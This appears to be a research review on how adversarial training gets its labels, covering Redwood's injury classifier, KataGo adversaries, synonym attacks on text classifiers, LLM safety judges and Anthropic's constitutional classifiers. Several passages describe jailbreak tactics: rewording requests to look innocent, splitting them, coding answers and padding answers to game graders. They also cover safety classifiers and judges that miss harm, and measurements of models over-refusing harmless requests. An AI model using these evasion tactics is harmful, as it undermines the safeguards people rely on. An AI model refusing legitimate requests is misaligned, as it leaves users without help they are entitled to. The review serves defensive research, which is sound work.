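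The attackers' own judgement would have been a poor source of labels. These contractors could submit only text they believed to be injurious, but labellers marked just 46% of the handwritten snippets and 62% of the tool-assisted ones as injurious. These figures may leave out snippets marked "unsure", which training treated as injurious. A later post gives 79% for the tool-assisted training snippets, perhaps because it counts the "unsure" ones.

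Only 21% of the paraphrases were injurious, although the researchers told GPT-3 to preserve any implied injury. If they paraphrased all the handwritten snippets equally, more than half of the injuries seem to have disappeared. The selection step probably made this worse, because the program kept paraphrases that got past the classifier, whether they fooled it or no longer described an injury. The paraphrases therefore needed new labels.

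More than 100 people labelled text for the project, though 25 of them did over 95% of the work. They first had to label ten test snippets correctly, and the researchers audited some of their later labels. Two people labelled each snippet in the test data, and a more trusted auditor settled disagreements. The two disagreed on 0.39% of ordinary snippets and 10.2% of adversarial ones. The gap partly reflects how rare injuries are in ordinary text. Only 2,447 of the 100,033 ordinary snippets were injurious, and the 391 disagreements equal 16% of that number. When ordinary text hints at an injury, people may find it nearly as hard to agree on a label as they do for adversarial text.

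### What improved and what did not

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time that contractors needed to find a new failure. The table gives the average number of minutes per failure.

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 | 13 |
| After all three rounds | 44 | 26 |

The final classifier also caught most of the attacks that contractors had designed against earlier versions. Attacks designed against the final version worked nearly as well on the earlier versions, so most of its weaknesses were probably old ones that training had not removed.

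Adversarial training did not measurably change performance on ordinary text. The researchers had set a strict threshold, rejecting any sentence that scored above about 0.2%. This discarded about a quarter of the harmless snippets but hardly affected the quality of the filtered stories, because the language model could generate another sentence. At this threshold, the classifier missed 2 of the 2,447 injurious test snippets both before and after adversarial training. With so few failures, even a large improvement would have been hard to detect.

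Four months after the paper, Ziegler (2022) was more critical of the project in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. The project had aimed for a system that never produced an injury, as far as anyone could tell, and fell well short. After about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool, one researcher had found a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of being injurious.

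Nobody would dispute the label of that sentence, so ambiguity doesn't explain the failure. Ziegler offers several other explanations. The contractors had to push the score as low as possible while still describing an injury, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, and the classifier saw few blatant ones in training. The team updated the model only once while collecting the tool-assisted examples, so contractors could keep reusing the same tricks. The classifier may also have learned to recognise the contractors' style of writing, which would make their attacks harder without making the classifier better at recognising injuries in general.

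The classifier also failed to learn its adversarial training data. With the usual 50% threshold instead of the strict one, it classified over 99% of the tool-assisted validation snippets as safe, although people had labelled most of them injurious. Ziegler suggests that the model was too small to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples. If so, correct labels could not have helped much. At 26 minutes per example, producing a set the size of CIFAR-10's training data would take attackers nearly 22,000 hours, not including the time to check the labels.

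The researchers also tried to automate the attacker, but a program that writes new text cannot determine whether the text is injurious. If a language model could judge this better than the classifier, the researchers could use that model as the classifier instead. They rewarded a language model for writing text on which two classifiers disagreed, since at least one classifier had to be wrong. The researchers needed injurious text that a classifier had missed, but the model often produced harmless sentences that one had wrongly rejected. It also tended to produce the same kinds of text repeatedly.

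### Training on questions written to fool a model

The results of a randomised study fit the suspicion that models learn the style of their attackers. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers either to write questions in the ordinary way or to work with a model in real time and try to write questions it would answer wrongly. They then trained a variety of models on each set of questions.

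Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial datasets but worse on a diverse collection of test sets from other domains. The most likely reason is that people trying to fool a model write an unusual selection of questions, and a model trained on them learns to answer them at the expense of other questions. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group had better writers. The adversarial questions may have had more wrong labels, but that alone would not explain why the same models did better on other adversarial data.

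Human labels solve only part of the problem in adversarial training, because the attacker still chooses which inputs need labels. In the Redwood project, the attackers tended to choose borderline injuries, and the blatant failures remained.

### Recalculating the label

In physical simulation, a program can compute the right answer for a perturbed input. Chemists train neural networks to predict the energy of a molecule from the positions of its atoms, because calculating the energy from physical theory is slow. An attack can move the atoms slightly to find an arrangement where the network's prediction is poor. The developer then runs the slow calculation on the new arrangement and adds the arrangement to the training data, with the calculated energy as its label.

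The copied label would nearly always be wrong here. Take two bonded atoms with energy 10 × (d − 1)², where d is the distance between them in suitable units. At d = 1, the energy is 0. If an attack stretches the bond to 1.2, the energy rises to 10 × 0.2² = 0.4. The copied label would still be 0, so training on it would teach the network that stretching the bond doesn't change the energy. Recalculating the label as 0.4 lets the network learn how the energy changes.

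The attack also needs the correct energy. Suppose a network predicts 0 at every distance. At 1.2, an attack that uses the copied label would find no error, but one that uses the recalculated energy would find an error of 0.4. Running the calculation at every step may be too slow. A faster method is to train several networks, look for arrangements where their predictions disagree, and run the full calculation only on those. This method misses arrangements where all the networks make the same mistake.

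A calculated label is only as accurate as the physical theory behind it, and most practical calculations use approximations. But no person has to label each molecule, and the label does not become unreliable when the network improves, as a copied image label can. The method still requires computing time and a search for arrangements of atoms that the network gets wrong.

### Go, where the rules decide who won

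The board game Go has an exact rule for the result of a finished game, but this has not been enough to make Go programs robust. The leading open-source program, KataGo, learns mainly by playing against itself. It chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, and KataGo plays better than any human with about 64 or more visits per move.

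Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it loses to human amateurs. It wins with the cyclic attack, in which KataGo forms a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups and fails to detect that the ring is in danger of capture. Human experts can learn the attack and use it without a computer.

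Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against such attacks:

- **Practice positions.** From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its training games from handwritten positions based on the cyclic attack, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo played both sides from there.
- **Repeated rounds.** Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary, trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo, and continued for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the adversary and the rest were against itself.
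- **A different network.** They replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. This was a test of whether the old design caused the weakness.

The adversarially trained versions defended well against the attacks they had trained on. The version with practice positions never lost to the original adversary. In the repeated rounds, KataGo soon won over 95% of games against the adversary it was training against. Tseng and colleagues then trained or adapted further adversaries, with these results:

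| Defence | New attack | KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
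| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack, which was new, leads KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then prevents it from recapturing. The other attacks were variants of the cyclic one, with rings and inner groups of different shapes. People find these variants about equally easy to defend against, but what KataGo learned from one did not carry over reliably to the next. In February 2024, the developer added positions from the gift attack and the newer cyclic attack to KataGo's training, but another cyclic attack still won 56% of games against the version from May.

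The attacks also took little computing power. Training the gift adversary took 6% of the computing power that had gone into its target, and the separately trained adversary took less than 5%. The defences did make attacks harder, especially when KataGo searched more, as the 4% in the table shows. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power, and they think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might give full protection. In their experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the defence.

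The rules decide the result of every finished game, so incorrect scoring cannot explain these failures. But the result is a less reliable label for earlier positions. If a player is winning at move 50 but loses through a blunder at move 150, a network that learns to predict the result from move 50 receives the label "lost". Over many games these errors average out for good play, but perhaps not for the rare positions that attackers choose.

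Robustness may also be harder to achieve in Go than in image classification, because the adversary can steer a game through a long series of moves, whereas a standard image attack makes one small change to an existing picture. But it should be easier in other ways, since the program is far better than any human on average and the adversary can play only legal moves. Tseng and colleagues suggest self-play as a likely cause of the weakness, because an opponent with the same blind spot will rarely exploit it. The results are good evidence that correct feedback does not guarantee robustness, but we can't estimate from them how much of the error on images would remain with correct labels.

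### Labels for chosen points, or counterexamples

In learning theory, Gourdeau and colleagues make the difference between labelling and searching more exact by comparing two kinds of help for a learner that already has random labelled examples. With a local membership query, the learner picks a point near a training example and receives its true label. With a local equivalence query, the learner submits its whole model to the oracle mentioned earlier, which returns a counterexample if the model is wrong anywhere near a training example. Both queries concern exact-in-the-ball error, which allows the true label to change within the ball.

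A class containing a single point shows why this matters. Suppose each input is a row of 100 switches, and the true answer is "yes" for one secret setting and "no" for all the others. A training example has the label "no", and an adversary may flip up to three switches. The number of versions to check is:

1 (no flips) + 100 (one flip) + 4,950 (two flips) + 161,700 (three flips) = 166,751

The learner already has the label of the original, which leaves 166,750 versions. Each "no" rules out only the version queried. The learner will need about 83,000 queries on average to find the secret setting if it is among these versions, and all 166,750 to be sure that it is not. A person who took three seconds per answer would need 139 hours to label every version of this one training example.

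With an equivalence query, the learner submits the model "always no". The oracle either returns the secret setting or confirms that none is within three flips, so one query is enough. Ordinary adversarial training would not find the secret setting, because "always no" matches the copied label everywhere.

Label queries are more useful when each answer gives information about many points. If the true rule is a cut-off on a number line, the learner can query the midpoint of the uncertain range and halve the range each time, so ten queries narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. Whether true labels for chosen points are enough therefore depends on the kind of rule the learner is trying to find.

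Gourdeau and colleagues prove that label queries are not enough for conjunctions, which are rules that output "yes" exactly when certain switches are on and certain others are off. If the training inputs are uniformly random and the adversary may flip k switches, where k is at least 2 and at most a quarter of the total, the learner needs at least 2^k random examples and 2^(k−1) label queries. For k = 30, that is about a billion examples and half a billion queries. This is because, much as with the single secret point, a conjunction with many conditions outputs "no" for nearly every input, and each "no" rules out very few of the possible conjunctions. The result holds for any query radius, so letting the learner ask about more distant points does not help.

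### Why the search must reach as far as the adversary

Equivalence queries are also limited when their radius is smaller than the adversary's. Suppose every training input has all its switches off, the adversary may flip three, and the oracle checks only up to two flips. The true rule could be "yes when switches 1 to 3 are on" or "yes when switches 1 to 4 are on". Both rules give "no" within two flips, so the oracle confirms the model "always no" in either case. But if the adversary turns on switches 1 to 3, the first rule gives "yes" and the second "no". Any answer the model gives there is wrong under one of the rules, and the learner can't find out which rule is true with any number of queries. An oracle that checked up to three flips could reveal the difference.

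This proof depends on an unusual distribution in which all the training inputs are the same. Gourdeau and colleagues use it because they want a guarantee that holds for every distribution, and one counterexample rules that out. The proof does not show that a smaller query radius is useless on ordinary data.

When the query radius equals the adversary's, conjunctions become easy to learn. With 100 switches, there are 200 possible conditions, since the rule might require each switch to be on or to be off. The learner begins with a model that demands all 200 at once and therefore always answers "no". It then uses each training example labelled "yes", and each counterexample, in the same way:

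1. Look for conditions in the model that this input does not meet.
2. Delete them, since the true answer is "yes" and the rule cannot require them.
3. Ask the oracle again, and move to the next training example once it confirms agreement.

The model never deletes a condition that the true rule requires, so it is never less strict than the true rule. Every counterexample is therefore an input that the true rule labels "yes" and the model labels "no", and each one removes at least one condition. A deletion only moves the model closer to the true rule, so it cannot undo an earlier confirmation. With at most 200 counterexamples and one confirmation per training example, 1,000 training examples need at most 1,200 queries.

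For continuous inputs, the number of queries may have no limit. On the number line, an oracle can keep returning counterexamples closer and closer to the true cut-off, and the model never reaches it. Gourdeau and colleagues avoid this by limiting the adversary's precision, so that a counterexample counts only if the model is wrong everywhere within a small distance of it. On a line from 0 to 1 with a precision of 0.001, an optimal learner makes at most eight mistakes.

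The table compares these results with two from the thesis *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* for learners that have only random examples. A monotone conjunction can require switches to be on, but not off.

| Help for the learner | Distribution of inputs | Query radius | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | None | Impossible for every non-trivial class, even against one flip |
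| None | Similar inputs have similar probabilities | None | Possible for monotone conjunctions if the number of flips grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of switches |
| Labels for chosen points | Uniform | Any | Conjunctions need exponentially more data as the number of flips grows |
| Counterexamples | Any | Smaller than the adversary's | Impossible for conjunctions and many other classes |
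| Counterexamples | Any | Equal to the adversary's | Possible for conjunctions, with few queries |

The positive results assume that the learner can fit every answer the oracle gives, which the injury classifier did not do, and that somebody can build the oracle. In the switch example, a program with an exact rule could check the model on all 166,751 versions of an example, and checking 50,000 training examples would take only about 8 billion comparisons. For a CIFAR-10 image, each of the 3,072 values can take up to 17 levels within eight brightness steps of the original, which gives about 10^3,780 versions. No program can check them all, so in practice an attack has to search for counterexamples, and a person or a rule has to confirm that the model is wrong on them. Redwood's contractors and the Go adversaries both acted as imperfect oracles of this kind, since they could supply counterexamples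 but could not confirm that the model was right.

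## Perturbed text and the training of language models to refuse

An attack on an image can change every pixel so slightly that no one notices. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) points out that text has no equivalent, because changing even one letter produces a visibly different sentence. A defender who perturbs text therefore needs some other reason to think that the original label still applies.

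The number of changed words does not determine whether a text keeps its label. For a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, "The plot is never dull" is a positive review. Replacing "never" with "always" changes one word in five and makes it negative. "I was gripped from start to finish" shares no words with the original but is still positive. A limit of one changed word would therefore allow the first change, even though it reverses the label, and exclude the second.

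Preserving the meaning is not quite the right requirement either, because the meaning and the correct label can change independently. Changing "a moving film" to "a funny film" alters the meaning, but the review stays positive. Morris and colleagues give an example of the reverse. If the task is to tell modern English from Shakespearean English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

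### What people made of automatic word swaps

Many early attacks on text classifiers replaced words with supposed synonyms. An attack program lists candidate replacements for a word, discards those that fail automatic filters, and keeps one that makes the classifier less confident. It repeats this with other words until the classifier's answer changes. The filters mostly use embeddings, which are lists of numbers a model assigns to words or sentences, with similar numbers for similar text. A swap passes if the new embedding is close enough to the old one.

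Morris and colleagues asked people whether such swaps preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.28 for the TextFooler attack and 2.70 for GeneticAttack, both well below 4, which meant "agree". In one case TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's answer changed from positive to negative, and most readers would probably agree with the new answer. Training on the altered sentence with the original's positive label would teach the model to treat "baffling" as praise.

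They then tightened TextFooler's filters until people on average roughly agreed that the meaning was preserved, and added a grammar checker. The table shows the average rating and the percentage of attacks that succeeded, before and after the change. The last two datasets, for which they collected no ratings, are used to test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another.

| Dataset | Rating before / after | Attack success before / after |
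|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 / 4.06 | 85.0 / 13.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 / 3.94 | 93.2 / 5.3 |
| Movie Review sentences | 3.37 / 4.18 | 86.6 / 10.6 |
| SNLI | not rated | 94.5 / 7.2 |
| MNLI | not rated | 95.1 / 14.8 |

With the tightened filters, attack success fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. Strict filters also reject valid swaps, so the drop doesn't show that this share of the original attacks was invalid. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) found that the filters are bad at distinguishing valid swaps from invalid ones. Sentences in which they swapped in antonyms scored about as close to the original as sentences with real synonyms. When they deliberately put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each sentence, the grammar checker found only 0.97 errors. The tightened attack therefore probably still produced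 ungrammatical text that the checker missed.

Chiang and Lee also examined 26,600 word replacements made by an attack that takes its synonyms from a dictionary database. Only about 20% were synonyms of the original word in the sense that the sentence used, and about 75% were synonyms of some other sense. In "I highly recommend it", "commend" fits, but the database also offers "urge", as in recommending that someone stay at home. These figures come from software that guesses each word's sense, not from human readers. They also don't measure whether a replacement changes the correct label, since "I highly urge it" is bad English but still a positive review.

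Human labels suggest that perturbed text keeps its class more often than its exact meaning. For *Double Perturbation* (2021), people judged the sentiment of texts before and after a synonym swap, using 100 successful attacks on a sentiment classifier. Their answer stayed the same for 85% of the original texts and for 71% of the altered texts on which the swap fooled the model. Some of the changed answers may reflect ordinary inconsistency between readers, since 15% changed even on the original texts. For *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), people judged instead whether the new word preserved the meaning, and they tended to say no for every attack tested.

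The largest check of this kind is a benchmark called AdvGLUE. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) applied 14 kinds of attack to a standard set of language tasks. Five people labelled each example that passed automatic filters, and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed on the original label. They report that around 90% of the generated examples either changed the meaning or misled people, but their own breakdown suggests a lower share. The filters removed 60% to 80% of the examples before anyone read them, mostly because the example did not fool two other models or changed too many words. Of the examples that people read, 30% to 40% failed because people disagreed and 20% to 30% because people agreed on a different label, which leaves between 30% and 50% valid.

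Even that range may be too low for attacks in general. The automatic step kept only examples that fooled three models, and an example whose true label has changed will be counted as fooling every accurate model, so the step probably raised the share of bad labels.

The remaining examples were still hard for models, even though their labels were correct. The best model of the time averaged 60.9 on AdvGLUE, compared with 92.7 on the ordinary version of the same tasks. The best result from a robust training method was a rise from 50.2 to 53.7 for one model. The scores are low partly because Wang and colleagues selected examples that fooled similar models, but people had no such trouble with them.

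Morris and colleagues also tried retraining on their swaps. From 9,595 film review sentences, the original TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples and the stricter version produced 825. Adding the larger set to the training data slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary test sentences, while adding the smaller set slightly raised it. Bad labels are a natural explanation, but the larger set was also about nine times as large. Neither set made the model significantly harder to attack.

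### When the correct label is "refuse"

Language models generate text instead of choosing from a list of classes, but developers train them to refuse harmful requests. The label of a request is then the right kind of response, in the simplest case "answer" or "refuse". A jailbreak is a way of wording or presenting a harmful request so that the model answers it anyway. The obvious defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate many rewritten versions of known harmful requests, label them all "refuse", and retrain the model on them.

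Copying the label is as risky here as it is for film reviews. A model should refuse to answer "How do I break into my neighbour's house?" Changing one word gives "How do I break into my own house?", which someone who has lost their keys might ask. If the program copies the label, the model learns to refuse that person. It may also learn to refuse any request containing "break into", including questions about how to break into the music industry. The opposite error can occur if a rewrite turns an innocent request into a harmful one and keeps the label "answer".

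The search for jailbreaks makes this worse, because it keeps the rewrites that the model answers, and a good model answers harmless requests. Suppose a program makes 1,000 rewrites of harmful requests, of which 100 have become harmless, and the model answers 95% of the harmless ones and 2% of the harmful ones. The program then collects 95 + 18 = 113 apparent jailbreaks, 84% of which are harmless. If further training cuts the model's failures on harmful rewrites to 0.5%, the program collects about 100 apparent jailbreaks, about 95% of which are harmless. As with images, the share of wrong labels among the new training examples rises as the model improves.

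Anthropic paid outsiders to attack a guarded version of its language model, Claude. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that rewording a question until it looked innocent was one of the two most successful strategies. One attacker replaced the name of a toxin with the word "protein". The answers could still earn points from the automatic grader, but Sharma and colleagues doubted that many of them would be as useful to a criminal as an answer to the original question.

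Sharma and colleagues gave a random tenth of the attackers' prompts to a version of the model trained only to be helpful, not to refuse. It answered the original question in sufficient detail for only about 16% of them. The researchers say the figure is low because attackers had changed what the questions meant. Some of the other 84% were probably harmful requests too garbled or disguised for the model to follow. But a developer who labelled all these prompts "refuse" would still be training the model on many requests that don't need to be refused.

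### How often models refuse innocent requests

Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests. To measure it, researchers give a model harmless prompts that sound dangerous and count the refusals. A typical evaluation, in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), uses 962 prompts from the OR-Bench collection and 214 from the XSTest collection. A second language model classifies each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and the over-refusal rate is the share of responses classified as either kind of refusal.

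Current models do well on the older collections. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) pooled 7,664 prompts from ten public test suites, 5,914 of them from over-refusal benchmarks, and gave each prompt once to six models. It describes the classic over-refusal suites as close to saturated, meaning that models have little room left to improve on them. This is encouraging for the kinds of question those suites contain, but it is weaker evidence about new kinds, because the suites are public and developers can tune their models on them. Sharma and colleagues, for example, used OR-Bench to set the thresholds of their classifiers.

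A low refusal rate can also come from a model that refuses too little. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of 19 models on 141 prompts about biological research, argues that refusal rates rank models incorrectly in this field. It therefore adds 15 control prompts that a well-aligned model should refuse at least 95% of the time, and runs each five times on every model. Without them, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score for over-refusal. The 15 prompts can identify a model that is plainly too permissive, but they are too few to rank the careful ones.

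The correct label is also hard to settle in biology. A vaccine researcher and someone with worse intentions may send the same question about how a virus infects cells. If the original question has no clear label, there is none to copy to a rewrite, however carefully the rewrite preserves its meaning.

### Letting a model judge the answer

Instead of copying the original request's label, the program can label a rewritten request according to the model's answer. A second model, the judge, classifies the answer as harmful or harmless. If it is harmful, the program trains the first model to refuse that request. If the rewrite has made the request harmless, the answer should be harmless too, and the program doesn't train the model to refuse it. The label then depends on the judge correctly classifying the kinds of answer that attacks produce.

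*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested this with 6,642 human labels. The researchers, led by Leo Schwinn's group at the Technical University of Munich, put 100 harmful requests from a standard benchmark to four open models, using several kinds of attack. People rated each answer from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 or higher counted as harmful. The researchers then compared these ratings with the verdicts of four widely used judges on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would be right half the time. On unmodified requests, one judge was right between 45% and 58% of the time, depending on which model had written the answer. Changing the judges' thresholds did not make them reliable.

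This test is unusually hard because people labelled only answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. Labelling thousands of obvious refusals would have wasted the budget. The four judges would score much better on a set that included those refusals, but developers care about the hard cases, since an answer has to be flagged before it can count as a successful attack or lead to a new training example.

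People apparently rejected 78% of the flagged answers as false alarms, since the paper counts 5,205 harmless answers and 1,437 harmful ones. It prints the percentages the other way round, but it also says that the lowest ratings were the most common, which supports the counts. One attack added to the false alarms by trying up to 10,000 variations of each request until the judge flagged an answer. On one model, that attack looked like the strongest of those compared, but it was the weakest once the researchers corrected for false alarms.

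All the requests in this study were harmful to begin with, so a false alarm usually meant that a judge had mistaken a refusal or an evasive answer for compliance. Training on those false alarms would have taught the model to refuse requests that it should refuse. A false alarm does more damage when rewriting has made the request harmless, because the program then adds a "refuse" label to a request that the model was right to answer.

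Judges also miss harmful answers. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, in different styles. Human labels barely changed. When the answers read like stories, one judge's rate of missed harm rose from 12% to 36% and another's from 50% to 70%, while a third, LLaMA Guard, missed slightly less. When they instead left the harmful content in place and added harmless text around it, WildGuard, the most accurate judge on the unaltered answers, missed all 50 harmful ones, and LLaMA Guard missed 28%, up from 4%. With only 50 harmful answers, a change of a few percentage points is one or two answers, but the larger changes are far too big to be chance.

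Combining several judges helps less than one might hope, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. When every other judge had misjudged an answer, the remaining judge's accuracy fell as low as 17%. It would not have fallen if the judges' mistakes were independent.

Newer judges may well be better, since the four in that study are now fairly old and small, but agreement between recent models is still uneven. In the door-in-the-face study, two GPT models judged whether a fully cooperative answer to each prompt would provide something usable, such as a procedure, or only an opinion or explanation. They agreed on 92.0% of 2,490 prompts, while a pair from two different companies agreed on 75.9% of 399. Neither figure measures how often the models were right. Models from one family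 may agree more because they share more habits, but the 399 prompts were also a different and perhaps harder selection.

### Writing the rule before the example

The order can also be reversed, so that the label exists before the text does. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers work this way. They are separate models that screen what users send to Claude and what it writes back. Their training data come from a "constitution", which in this case is a list of rules in ordinary language that describe permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, explaining high-school chemistry is on the permitted list, and acquiring restricted chemicals is on the other. Sharma and colleagues describe the procedure roughly as follows:

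1. Write the two lists.
2. Have a language model with no training to refuse write requests for each category, and both harmful and harmless answers to them.
3. Discard any text in which that model refused after all.
4. Multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques.
5. Add a large pool of ordinary harmless text, and train the classifiers on everything.

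A text that the model wrote for a restricted category is labelled "harmful", so nobody has to judge each example. When a new threat appears, developers can add a rule and generate new data. But the label can be wrong if the rule is wrong or if the model didn't write text that fits the category. For example, a request written for the category "acquiring restricted chemicals" might be a harmless question about shipping regulations, and it would still be labelled "harmful".

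Step 4 also reintroduces copied labels, because the method assumes that translation, paraphrase and disguise leave the content unchanged. Sharma and colleagues don't report human labels for the rewritten texts in the main account of their method. Language models have improved a great deal since GPT-3 paraphrased the injuries for Redwood Research, but some paraphrases probably still lose the harmful part. In a later evaluation, Sharma and colleagues discarded jailbreak attempts that could not get a harmful answer even from a model not trained to refuse. Applied to training data, the same check would remove many rewrites that no longer ask for anything harmful. It would also discard some real but ineffective attacks, and it relies on a model to judge the answers.

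For *Constitutional adapters* (2026), researchers generated training text from Claude's published constitution, a much broader document than the lists above. Claude Opus 5 wrote, rewrote and scored the text. Using one model for all three steps is convenient, but it makes misreadings harder to catch, because a model that misunderstands a passage in the constitution will probably write a bad example and then give it a good score.

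The first version of the classifiers held up well against outside attackers, who worked for an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on nearly all the forbidden questions. But it also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues had deliberately made it strict, so wrong labels may not be the main reason it refused so much. For the next version, they greatly expanded the list of permitted content, varied the training examples more and reset the thresholds. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, this version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was more noticeable on questions about chemistry.

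### Labels for whole conversations

Attackers got around classifiers that read a question and its answer separately. They split a harmful request into several harmless-looking pieces, or had the model answer in a code that made no sense without the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, responded by giving one label to the whole exchange. This corrects a fault in the earlier labels, because whether an answer is harmful can depend on the question. An answer that appears to be about cooking, for example, can now count as harmful if the question established that the ingredients stand for something else.

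The new labels create a different problem because they describe the whole exchange, while the classifier has to judge an answer as the model writes it and stop it as soon as it becomes harmful. Suppose two answers open with the same harmless paragraph, and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. If every point in an answer is given the final label, the shared paragraph is labelled "harmful" in one example and "harmless" in the other. A classifier trained on both will learn to give this harmless paragraph a 50% chance of being harmful.

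Cunningham and colleagues reduce this effect in their linear probe, a very cheap classifier that reads the numbers Claude computes internally while it writes. The probe gives each point in the text a score, positive if it looks harmful and negative if it looks harmless, averaged over 16 tokens (words or parts of words). In training, each point counts towards the loss in proportion to the exponential of its score:

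weight of point t = exp(score at t) / the sum of exp(score) over all points

If a probe scores a harmful answer at just two points, it might give −4 to a harmless opening and +2 to a dangerous passage. The exponentials are about 0.018 and 7.39, so the opening gets about 0.2% of the weight and its wrong label hardly matters. In a harmless answer, a mistakenly high score gets nearly all the weight, so training penalizes false alarms heavily. Nobody has to mark where the harm begins, but the method relies on the probe already being able to locate the harm roughly. If the probe gives the opening a high score early in training, the wrong label there will reinforce the mistake.

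The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The last column gives the share of real traffic that each system would have refused.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
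| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, then a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

They recommend the last system, mainly because it costs so little to run. They describe its refusal rate as a large improvement on the earlier 0.38%, but the fairer comparison is with their own version of the older design, which refused 0.073%. The two exchange systems without a probe refused even less, which fits their finding that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers did. One vulnerability is too few to rank the systems' robustness with much confidence. If the last system were exactly as weak as the first, attackers would find about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

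A refusal rate of 0.05% is negligible for most people who use Claude, but the rate could be much higher for the few who ask about pathogens or toxic chemicals. If 1% of traffic concerned those subjects and all the refusals fell there, the system would refuse 5% of that traffic. Some of those refusals could be correct, since some of the requests may be harmful, and Cunningham and colleagues do not report separately how many of the flagged requests were innocent.

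The robustness figures for both generations of classifiers also depend on model judges. To grade an attack, a model lists the details that a full answer would contain and checks how many appear in the attacker's result. Some of the attackers in the study by Sharma and colleagues exploited this by eliciting very long answers, which scored points because of their length. Rules can supply the classifiers' labels, but a person or a model still has to read the answers to measure whether the classifiers worked.

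### Perturbing the model's internal state

Latent adversarial training leaves the text of the request alone and changes what happens inside the model. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers before it produces an answer. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) splits the model into two parts. The earlier layers, f, turn the request x into activations, and the later layers, g, turn the activations into a response. The attack adds a perturbation δ between the two, and training minimises the average of

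L( g( f(x) + δ ), y )

where y is the desired response, such as a refusal. The attack uses projected gradient descent, as for images, and keeps the overall size of δ below a fixed limit. In the targeted version, each harmful request comes with a harmful response as well as the desired one, and the attack pushes the model towards the harmful response. Training then teaches the later layers to refuse anyway. The idea is that jailbreaks must ultimately work by changing the activations, so a model that withstands direct changes to them may also withstand wordings that nobody has thought of.

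This method is attractive because the original label still applies. The request still reads "How do I break into my neighbour's house?", word for word, so "refuse" is still the right response. The label is correct as long as somebody labelled the original request correctly, and the program needs no judge, paraphrase or rule.

But the later layers receive only the activations, and the perturbed activations may be the ones that a different request would have produced. Suppose the activations for the neighbour's house and for one's own house are 3 units apart. An attack limited to 2 units cannot get from the first to the second, but an attack limited to 4 units can, and the program would then train the model to refuse at the point where it should help someone who has lost their keys. This is the problem of an excessive radius again, and it is harder to detect here because nobody can read a perturbed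 list of activations and say which request it stands for, the way anyone can look at a perturbed picture of a horse and say whether it is still a horse. Many such lists probably correspond to no possible request, and then it is unclear what a correct label would mean.

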